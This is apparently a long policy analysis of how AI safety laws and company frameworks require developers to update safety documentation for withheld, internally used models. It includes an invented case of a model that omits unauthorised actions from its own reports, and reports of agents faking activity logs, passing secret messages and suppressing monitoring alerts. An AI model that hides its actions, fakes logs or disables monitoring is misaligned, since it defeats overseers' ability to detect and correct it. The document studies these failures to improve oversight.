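A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all of this in a system card.

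A developer that keeps a model inside the company has not deployed it and owes no report. Anthropic could therefore use Model 2 without publishing a card for it, and OpenAI does not need one for GPT-6.1 Astra unless it has given the model to outsiders for their own use. Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, which was a deployment if they received it mainly to do their own work. Google's partners were reportedly testing Gemini 3.5 Pro, and giving them access would not be a deployment if the main purpose was evaluation. Because the law refers to the "primary" purpose, it is debatable whether a model has been deployed when a partner receives it for evaluation and then relies on it for months.

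SB 53 also does not require developers to update a transparency report in response to new evidence. A developer must publish again only when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and its own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A discovery about a model whose weights have not changed does not by itself require a new report, even if the model is on sale.

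### A framework the developer has to follow

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and how it reviews risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally".

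Under SB 53, if a developer commits in its framework to reassessing an internal model within 30 days of discovering a serious fault, the state can seek a penalty if the developer misses the deadline. The law does not set that deadline, so the strongest duty to update in California may be one that the company wrote for itself. A promise in a separate voluntary policy does not automatically become enforceable, so it matters which document the company designates as its framework.

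Companies thus have a reason to promise less, as the Supreme Court feared federal land managers would. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly for this law, already says only that risk assessments "may take place" throughout a model's life, which gives the state very little to enforce. A company can also amend its framework, which it must review at least once a year. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so readers can at least see when it weakens a promise about internal models.

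The first public dispute over this duty came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by departing from its own framework in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Because the model was public, outsiders could compare its release with OpenAI's promises, which they could not easily do for a model that only employees use.

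### The three-monthly summaries

Section 22757.12(d) comes closest to requiring regular updates on withheld models. If a large developer has made "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models, it must summarise that assessment for the Governor's Office of Emergency Services every three months. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing.

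This reporting rule works better for the developer with the June logs than most of the rules elsewhere, because it doesn't require anyone to decide that the model is more dangerous than an earlier one. If the company reassessed its internal use after finding that the model concealed failed steps, it would send the state a summary of the new assessment on the next scheduled date.

Because the duty covers "any" assessment, a developer that has made no new assessment may have nothing new to summarise. If a company has to report only the risk assessments it makes, and the law sets no minimum for them, it gains by making fewer or less rigorous ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn about this kind of incentive in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The framework limits the problem somewhat, because a company that promised regular assessments of internal use has to carry them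 out.

The sentence about scheduling ends "with written updates, as appropriate". If the updates are to the summaries, a developer might have to correct an earlier one before the next is due. If they are to the schedule, the developer only has to tell the office when the timetable changes. The word order slightly favours the second reading, since the phrase directly follows the words about communicating a schedule. Cal OES repeats the sentence unchanged on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A short regulation or guidance note could settle the point.

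The summaries cover only risks from internal use. If a developer stores a model but no longer uses it, a discovery that the weights would help someone build a weapon may never appear in a summary. The developer's framework must still cover the security of those weights.

### Incidents, and the deadlines for reporting them

Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not it has released the model. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

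- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

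If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the first heading, a company whose stored weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, when the warning would be much less useful.

California's incident report form asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The state sets a firm deadline for this first report but none for an amended report, which a developer "may" send if it learns more after filing. Drug sponsors, by contrast, must send follow-up information, and signatories of the EU Code must update an unresolved incident report every four weeks.

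The June logs could fall only under the fourth heading. During real work, the model hid failures from the people supervising it. But the developer could argue that a model which glosses over a failed step has not subverted anyone's monitoring, and that a few such cases do not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The first argument would be much weaker if the model had also deleted entries from its activity logs.

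Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July arguably fell outside the definition and so did not have to be reported. They thought the agents had possibly deceived OpenAI, and that the evaluation was arguably not designed to elicit this behaviour, since it was meant to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. A material increase in catastrophic risk seemed hardest to show, because nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services similarly told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

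Arnold and Llerena had written in July that public reporting did not show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local's summary, the outside investigators found in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make the case for deception much stronger than it was when Snow spoke, although the argument about catastrophic risk remains. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

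As the episode shows, a developer has to judge whether an incident is reportable when it knows least about it, and SB 53 has no express rule for reopening that judgment. A sensible reading is that the 15 days start when the developer discovers the facts that make the incident reportable, even if it has known about the incident for weeks. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting by investigating slowly.

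Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on whether information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures. Their standard is close to a test of material evidence and would very probably cover the June logs. They also want regular reports on non-public models, and a slower timetable for less urgent incidents so that staff can deal with the problem first.

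OpenAI itself has asked for a stronger law, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta had not triggered SB 53 either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her remark may be unfair to companies that file confidential summaries, but they cannot easily rebut it publicly without disclosing what they filed.

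### Can silence make an earlier statement misleading?

SB 53 bars any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Lawmakers added that exception while the bill was pending, according to a California Assembly analysis.

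Suppose the developer publishes a post in March assuring readers that its internal models report their work honestly enough for engineers to catch dangerous behaviour. The June logs contradict this. In September the post is still online and the developer has not mentioned the logs.

The developer can argue that it has broken no rule, because SB 53 prohibits making a misleading statement, and the company's statement was honest and reasonable when it was made in March. The exception for such statements is in the past tense, which suggests that a court should look at what the company knew at the time. The legislature also required updates to frameworks but made amended incident reports optional. Reading a general duty to correct old statements into the word "misleading" would make those choices rather pointless.

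The state could answer that the post describes how the company operates now, and that readers in September will take it that way. The legislature banned misleading statements as well as false ones, presumably to cover accounts that omit something readers need. It also directed courts to construe the Act liberally. If a company could publish an assurance and then stay silent about whatever undermined it, the ban would not protect the public after the day of publication.

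In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule in federal securities law covers half-truths, which are statements that mislead because the speaker has left out something important, but not pure omissions. That rule expressly mentions omitted facts and SB 53 does not, so the comparison, if anything, favours a developer that says nothing.

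A developer probably does not breach SB 53 by staying silent, but it probably can by repeating or relying on the old statement. If an executive gives the same assurance in September, or the company cites the March post in a successor's system card, the company has made a new statement. It can hardly claim good faith if the people responsible for that statement had read the logs. The answer is less clear if only the engineers had read them. The EPA's guidance on chemicals treats a company as knowing whatever any suitably qualified employee has learned. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer might be able to use its own poor internal communication as a defense.

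The ban has little effect on a withheld model that the company has never described in public, because there is no earlier statement that silence could make misleading. It has more effect on general assurances about testing, monitoring and internal safeguards, which evidence from an undisclosed model can make untrue.

### Confidential reports and capped penalties

The public can read a developer's framework and its transparency reports. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

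Almost all information about internal use is kept from the public. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict the internal-use reports to staff who specifically need them. According to the Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to publish the internal-use assessments. In the final Act, they justified the secrecy by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

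From 1 January 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Act does not require a similar report on the internal-use summaries. It expressly lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention sharing the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions of this kind, because information about unreleased models may matter most to federal national security officials.

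An employee can overcome some of these barriers. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and a monthly update on any investigation. An ordinary engineer who came across the June logs might not be covered by these provisions, but California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations.

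A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although some of the duties apply to them.

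### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Arnold and Llerena report that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. The June logs would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states about whether an incident was reportable, and a developer that persuaded itself that an incident was not reportable in California could use the same argument in New York and Illinois.

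When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, compared with California's 15 days from discovery. She also announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline is of limited use if it starts only when the company itself determines that an incident has occurred. The same problem weakens Anthropic's 30-day promise.

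Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), and the audits begin in 2028. Arnold and Llerena also complain that assessments of internal use could end up locked away in an Illinois state agency, so Illinois seems to share California's approach of collecting these assessments and restricting access to them.

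An auditor could check whether a company had reassessed its internal models as promptly as it promised, which neither a deadline nor a confidential summary can show. This would help only if the audit covers internal models and the auditor can read the underlying records, such as logs, because the finished documents will be consistent with one another even if the reassessment was late.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required annual outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believed the Hugging Face incident would have been reportable under that bill. He also wrote SB 53 and was running for Congress at the time, so he had reasons to defend the vetoed bill.

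### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified defendants. It relies on two much older laws. The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code allows public authorities to stop a public nuisance.

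SB 53 is not among the statutes listed on the complaint's title page. It could still be relevant, because a business practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact, so the state does not have to choose between SB 53 and those laws.

Many of the allegations concern models that the public could not use. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, although it had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Agents running on experimental models carried out the July attack. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before it, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

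The complaint also describes incidents that were little known or unknown outside OpenAI. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Other alleged targets include code databases and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) also reports an alleged intrusion in June into non-public data on Australian government websites. It notes that the figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of times it lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

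If the figure is right, OpenAI held a large body of evidence about its models' behaviour that its published documents did not reflect. The state alleges that it still cannot see most of that evidence. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of the full set of incidents. A subpoena can compel far more than the short description required in an SB 53 incident report. But the attorney general's office had to know what to ask for, and it learned of the July attack after Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it.

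Another allegation bears directly on SB 53's fourth kind of incident. Bonta says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as calling the company's safety promises deceptive. Switching off alerts to hide activity comes much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring than breaking into another company's server does. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

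The claim about misleading statements could clarify how far a developer must correct its public assurances, but it may not settle whether a developer can stay silent when an honest statement later becomes misleading. Bonta mainly argues that OpenAI's statements were misleading because the company was already failing to follow its own policies. If a court agrees, it will not need to decide that question. However, Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, while the outside investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. If OpenAI gave an assurance before May and did not correct it afterwards, a judge might still have to consider what the company should have done with the new evidence.

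The nuisance claim depends less on what OpenAI wrote. The state argues that unsafe development and testing endanger people and businesses that rely on connected computers, and that this harm outweighs the social value of such testing. A model can create that danger without being released, so cancelling its launch would not be a defence.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In an email to the Associated Press, he cited the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. He disputed the fairness of the suit more than any particular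 incident, though OpenAI may contest the facts when it answers in court. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself had called the July attack a "warning shot". No court has ruled on either claim.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named companies would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently. The state also wants an injunction and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. The injunction could matter most for withheld models, because a judge could order OpenAI to record every loss of control during testing and report it to the state, including the many that don't meet SB 53's definition of an incident.

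## One withheld model under each set of rules

Most rules for keeping safety documentation current require updates on scheduled dates, after certain changes, or both. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared EU, California and New York law with a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025 and found weaknesses in both methods. A model in internal use can change a great deal between reporting dates, and the company itself usually judges whether a change is material enough to require an update. The Senate bill would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

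The table sets the laws now in force, or about to be, beside company promises and older regimes that apply only by analogy.

| Rule and its force | What starts the duty | How important the evidence must be | Deadline | Who receives the update | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US impact statements (analogy) | New information or a changed plan while federal action remains | Significant; many courts ask for a "seriously different picture" | None fixed | The public | The end of the action |
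| US drug trials (analogy) | Safety information about a drug in trials | A potential serious risk | 15 days from the sponsor's determination; 7 days from first receipt for some fatal or life-threatening reactions | The FDA and trial doctors | The end of the trials and withdrawal of the application |
| US chemicals (analogy) | Information that a manufacturer, processor or distributor obtains | Reasonable support for a "substantial risk" | 30 days under EPA guidance | The EPA | Unclear once manufacture stops |
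| UK offshore installations (analogy) | A material change, other need for revision or a scheduled review | Enough to make a revision necessary | Before a material change; a review at least every five years | The regulator | Removal of the installation |
| Anthropic, off-cycle update (voluntary) | A determination about a model in internal use | Risk significantly greater than that of any publicly analysed model | 30 days from the determination | The public | The end of internal use |
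| Anthropic, Risk Report (voluntary) | The calendar | For most internal models, risk significantly greater than that of models in earlier reports | Every three to six months | The board, the Trust and staff; the public gets a redacted version | For an internal model, the end of its use |
| OpenAI (voluntary) | A move to the next stage, or a significant change in deployment | For a changed deployment, enough that the old report no longer reasonably applies | Before the next stage | Internal reviewers; the public at a major deployment | Not stated |
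| Google, safety case (voluntary) | Information from an external or high-risk internal deployment | Material to the safety case | None | An unnamed internal body | Not stated |
| Meta, preparedness report (voluntary) | Changed circumstances for a model that has a report | Enough to materially alter the risk assessment | Promptly | The public | Not stated |
| xAI (voluntary) | A yearly assessment, with optional checks between | For an optional check, a listed event or a material change in the basis for accepting the risk | Yearly | Nobody named | Not stated |
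| EU Code, Model Report (voluntary route to complying with a law) | Grounds to doubt the report on a model placed on the market | Justification "materially undermined" | A reasonable time, then five business days after internal approval | The AI Office | No stated end, though six-monthly updates stop at withdrawal |
| California and New York, internal-use summaries (law) | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | No threshold | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The state, in confidence | No further assessments to summarise |
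| California and New York, incident reports (law) | A critical safety incident | One of four statutory definitions | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The state | The report itself; California makes later amendments optional |

A developer that would rather say nothing has the most freedom to do so in the third column. The state summaries have no threshold of importance, but the officials who receive them keep them confidential.

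### 1 March: managers cancel the release

This section uses a new invented model. We set the example in 2027 so that New York's law is in force, but we use each rule as it was worded at the end of 2026. The developer is a large Californian company that has signed the EU Code. For the company policies, we consider what each company would have to do if the model were its own.

In the March test, the model carries out 1,000 tasks on a mock company network. In one run it finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to change a server it was told to leave alone. Managers cancel the release but let 300 engineers use the model on real servers, where software monitors for forbidden actions. The safety file records a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and the conclusion that the monitoring is sufficient.

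Cancelling the model's release removes most of the developer's documentation duties. The developer does not have to provide a transparency report under California's or New York's rules. On the narrow reading of the EU AI Act, it does not have to give the AI Office a Model Report either.

The remaining duties concern internal use. Under the EU Code, the developer may let its engineers use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. California requires the developer to follow its own framework when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively", but daily use by 300 engineers would almost certainly count. The developer must then send California a summary of its risk assessment on the next scheduled date. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026)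 describes New York's law as substantially identical, so the developer must send New York a summary too.

OpenAI would need a safety review before internal deployment. Google would need its reviewers to accept the risk if the engineers' work counted as high-risk. Meta would include the model in its regular assessment of internal use, and xAI might include it in its yearly assessment. One bad run in 1,000 would not be enough for Anthropic to determine whether the model posed significantly greater misalignment risk than anything it had publicly analysed. If Anthropic determined that day that the model did, it would have until 31 March to publish.

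Applied by analogy, the offshore rules are the strictest, because a regulator would have to accept the developer's safety case before any engineer used the model. The drug rules would require the developer to warn the engineers about the password.

### 20 April: a better test finds six failures

The old test's scoring program looked for forbidden actions in the model's own account of its work, so it missed any action the model left out. The new test checks the server logs. In 1,000 fresh runs, it finds six serious unauthorised actions. When staff apply the old program to the same runs, it catches one of the six.

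The two totals are weaker evidence than they look. At 95 per cent confidence, one failure in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.47 per cent. If both tests measured the same thing and the rate had not changed, chance would produce a split at least this uneven, with more failures in April, about 6 per cent of the time. The five failures that the old program missed are much better evidence because they show directly that the March test undercounted.

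If the engineers give the model 10,000 tasks a day and it behaves as it did in testing, it will take about ten serious unauthorised actions a day based on the March figure, or about sixty based on the April figure. Staff who can properly investigate ten alerts a day may not be able to investigate sixty.

The drug rules fit this discovery best, because they require a report of any clinically important rise in a known serious reaction. A sponsor that concluded on 20 April that such a rise had occurred would have to report it by 5 May. Under environmental law, the developer would have to take a hard look at the result only if the action is the programme of internal use rather than the release.

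The duties that bind the developer are slower. If it sent its last summaries to the two states on 31 March, the next ones are due on 30 June, ten weeks after the discovery. The test result is probably not a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the behaviour appeared in a test designed to look for it. Under the EU Code, the developer must check that the risk of internal use is still acceptable, but it has no Model Report on this model to correct.

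Anthropic would have until 20 May if it had not published an analysis of the model before and now determined that the risk was significantly greater. If it had published one in March, the 30 days might never start because of the flaw in its comparison rule. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust might hear sooner, because the policy has required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly since version 3.2.

OpenAI's testing rules would not apply, because the engineers use the model as before. If the model had reached the High threshold in any tracked category, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards could withstand the behaviour. Google might update a safety case if it had one. Meta could wait for its next regular assessment, and xAI could choose whether to run a smaller test.

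### The sibling's clean result

The developer also sells a sibling of the withheld model, which it trained separately using similar methods. It cleared the sibling for release after 1,000 runs of the old test with no failures. The sibling's Model Report gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the rate of serious unauthorised actions.

That bound is the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time. If the model fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in 1,000 runs is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 0.003. A model that failed in 0.3 per cent of runs would therefore pass the whole test about once in 20 attempts, and a worse model would pass less often. Statisticians approximate the bound as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean runs.

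Even a sound test with no failures can miss a low rate of serious unauthorised actions. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30 such actions a day.

The calculation also assumes that the test detects every failure. If it detects only a share *s* of them, the 1,000 clean runs limit the rate of *detected* failures to 0.3 per cent, and the bound on all failures becomes 0.3 per cent divided by *s*. The old program caught one of the six failures in April. If it does equally well on the sibling, *s* is one sixth and the bound rises to about 1.8 per cent. This estimate of *s* is very rough because it rests on six cases. If the sibling never mentions its unauthorised actions, *s* is zero and the test sets no limit.

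By 20 April the developer has lost its grounds for claiming a bound of 0.3 per cent, although the sibling's weights and behaviour have not changed since the day before and it may be perfectly well behaved. Running more tasks through the old program would not restore those grounds, since even a million clean runs would give no evidence about failures the program cannot detect. If the developer kept the server logs from the sibling's original test, it can apply the new scoring to them. Otherwise it has to run the new test.

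The withheld model's result therefore creates a clearer duty to update the sibling's documentation than the withheld model's. Under the EU Code, the developer has reasonable grounds to doubt an important part of the sibling's Model Report. It must update the report unless a prompt retest or other evidence shows that the justification still holds. Meta would have to revise the sibling's preparedness report promptly if the fault materially altered the risk assessment. Anthropic would cover the sibling in its next Risk Report, as it does every public model. California would not require a new transparency report, but repeating the 0.3 per cent figure to reassure people about catastrophic risk could now be a misleading statement.

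### Tracing the fault to the claims it affects

The developer has to work out which statements relied on the old test before it can correct them. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated way to do this, based on methods from self-driving vehicles. The developer writes its safety argument in a form that software can check against the current state of the system. It also attaches safety performance indicators to individual claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing that threshold casts doubt on the claim. Staff then trace which larger conclusions depend on that claim. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a template for a safety case about offensive cyber capabilities.

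For the withheld model, the top claim would be that engineers can safely use it on company servers. It might rest on three others:

- The model takes serious unauthorised actions in no more than 2 of every 1,000 tasks.
- The test detects the actions it is supposed to count.
- The monitoring software stops such actions before they cause harm.

The April result of 6 in 1,000 crosses the threshold for the first claim. Applying the old program to the April runs disproves the second claim. The sibling's safety case also uses that claim, so the software would flag it too, although no measurement of the sibling has changed. The third claim may still hold if the monitoring reads server logs. If the monitoring relies on the model's own reports, it has the same flaw as the old test, and the developer should restrict the model's access until the monitoring is fixed.

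This works only if somebody has written the second claim down. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for supporting a claim with evidence but no argument connecting the two. A file that cites "no failures in 1,000 runs" as direct evidence that "the sibling rarely exceeds its authority" has the same defect. The reader has to guess that the conclusion depends on the scoring program, and an engineer who finds a fault in the program has no obvious place to record it.

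A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer once a claim fails. Buhl and colleagues describe the method as assuming that a system is unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer therefore cannot leave the sibling's bound in place just because nobody has yet seen the sibling misbehave.

Software can monitor only the indicators that people have chosen. If nobody had thought to test the scoring program, no threshold would have been crossed in April. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the quality of the original argument still matters most, particularly for severe risks. The developer also sets its own thresholds, and with a limit of 10 in 1,000, the April result would not have triggered an alert.

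### 1 July: developers reuse the base model

On 1 July another team begins training a commercial successor from the withheld model's base. Further training could remove the tendency to take unauthorised actions, but it could also teach the successor to leave fewer traces of such actions.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the new team is still working on the same model. The developer must run lighter tests at the points set in its framework. Because the developer now plans to sell the result, it would struggle to describe the withheld version as pure research. Google's framework would also treat the two versions as one model.

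OpenAI's aspirational guidelines would call for safety documentation before reinforcement learning continued. At Meta, a team that treated the further training as immaterial could carry over a risk rating based on the faulty test. Anthropic's 30-day rule does not cover training, so it would apply only once staff began using the successor internally. California and New York require nothing new that day.

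Starting the training run is a new decision, so the duty under environmental law is clearer here than it was in April. Even under the coal ruling, the developer would have to check the old file before relying on it, unless the developer called the successor a separate project. An offshore operator making a comparable material change would first need its regulator's acceptance.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to say whether their internal models belong to the same family as their public ones. Outsiders could then trace a behaviour from one generation to the next. Here, the disclosure would tell the successor's future customers that the withheld model's record is relevant to them.

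### 1 September: the successor goes on sale

The release brings back nearly every duty that stopped applying in March. The developer must complete a full risk assessment and give the AI Office a Model Report by 1 September. It must also publish transparency reports under California and New York law. Anthropic would publish a system card, OpenAI would publish its test results, and Meta would publish a preparedness report. Google would have to finish a full capability assessment before the release.

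These documents describe the successor and may omit the April result. If the successor has no failures in 1,000 runs of the new test, the developer could truthfully report that result, with its 0.3 per cent bound, without mentioning that an earlier version failed six times. Meta's promise is the strongest here because its report must include evidence from earlier internal use. The AI Office should also learn of the withheld version from the EU Model Report. In California, the developer could leave out the old test, but it could hardly cite the March figure of 0.1 per cent in good faith.

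If the developer discloses the April result with the release, the public learns of it 134 days after the discovery. The withheld version may still be running on company servers, and the release does not correct that version's file.

### The case for a general duty

A general duty would close most of these gaps. It could require a developer to correct a safety document whenever new evidence undermines a claim that people still rely on, even if the developer has not released the model. The EU's test for Model Reports is close to this, but it applies only if a report exists.

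*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies may keep some of their most capable systems internal for as long as they use them. This would give a company an advantage in automating its research while competitors learned nothing about the system. The paper recommends that a developer prepare a safety case before using a system internally and, in some circumstances, share that case with government agencies. It would also count anything that invalidates the safety case or weakens a claim in it as an incident. By that definition, the result on 20 April is an incident even though nobody was hurt.

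Delaney and colleagues add a 14-day deadline. If the previous safety case no longer held, the developer would send the regulator an updated one, in this case by 4 May. If only part of it had failed, the developer could send a shorter update on that part by the same date. Quarterly reports would cover small changes that add up. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose a report after any significant change in how a company uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days.

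One reason for such a duty is that safety arguments become outdated at different rates. Delaney and colleagues divide them into claims about whether a model can cause harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether it would have the opportunity. They expect claims that a model cannot cause harm to fail soonest, because models keep improving. Claims about access and monitoring hold up best when people regularly try to defeat the controls. The March file relied on a low measured failure rate and on monitoring, and a single discovery about the scoring program could weaken both.

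Kwon and Casper note that user reports, independent research and press coverage provide information about public models. Internal models also lack these sources, so if the withheld model's file is wrong, the developer may be the only one who can find out.

Ordinary negligence law may already support a duty to update safety documentation. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 US case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs did without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Correcting a known error in a safety file also takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. A company's lawyers may worry that a dated correction increases that exposure, since it proves what the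 company knew and when. That proof helps a company that fixes the fault, but it is a problem for one that carries on as before.

### Would developers test less, or release more?

A company that has to report bad results has a reason to look for fewer of them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could make developers less willing to examine their own practices, and that frequent reporting could lead them to rush or misreport. In the example, the developer designed the April test voluntarily. If its duty to update had depended only on new evidence, it could have avoided that duty by keeping the old test.

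A duty to update therefore needs to come with a duty to test. Rules could require a developer to repeat certain tests on a schedule and to check that its scoring programs detect what they should. Delaney and colleagues would have companies explain any recommended evidence they leave out, so that the regulator can see which tests are missing. Confidential reporting would also remove some of the embarrassment. But a developer can run a poor test on schedule, and a regulator that reads only the results may never notice, so outside evaluators would need access to the models. Such access is feasible. Charnock and colleagues point to a 2026 exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

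The duty is less likely to discourage companies from withholding models. Releasing the model in March would have required a Model Report, transparency reports and regular updates, and a general duty would still have applied afterwards. A manager who wanted less paperwork would do better to delete the model, which is acceptable if nobody needs it.

### Dangerous details

A full account of the April failures would show how the model got past its restrictions and what the monitoring missed. Delaney and colleagues want companies to describe their protections against malicious employees in a separate confidential annex for regulators, because such an employee could use the description as a guide. They also advise companies to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read what they publish. Stix and colleagues would tell the public very little about internal models, partly to avoid encouraging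 competitors to race.

These are good reasons to give different readers different versions, all of which can still be accurate. The engineers need to know that the model uses passwords it finds. The regulator should have the logs and the details of the scoring fault. The public could learn that a better test had raised the measured failure rate from one to six in 1,000, and that the old test had missed most failures. This information would be of little use to an attacker. If the company's live monitoring had the same fault, the company could fix it before publishing.

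Charnock and colleagues similarly distinguish general methods for training a model to behave well, which a company can usually describe safely, from the specific safeguards meant to catch misbehavior. They concede that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator that objects to what it reads.

### Work on models nobody will use

Writing a full safety case for every experimental model would take specialists away from the models that matter. Delaney and colleagues would limit reporting to the riskiest internal system, with a note explaining why the safety argument also covers similar systems. Minor changes could wait for the quarterly report, and the developer could reuse recent results from expensive tests if they were still valid. If little had changed, the quarterly report could largely repeat the last one.

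Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a company draws up its first inventory of internal models, but they did not measure it. The burden could be substantial for a company whose internal models change every day. Because small changes add up, the company cannot save effort by looking only at the latest change.

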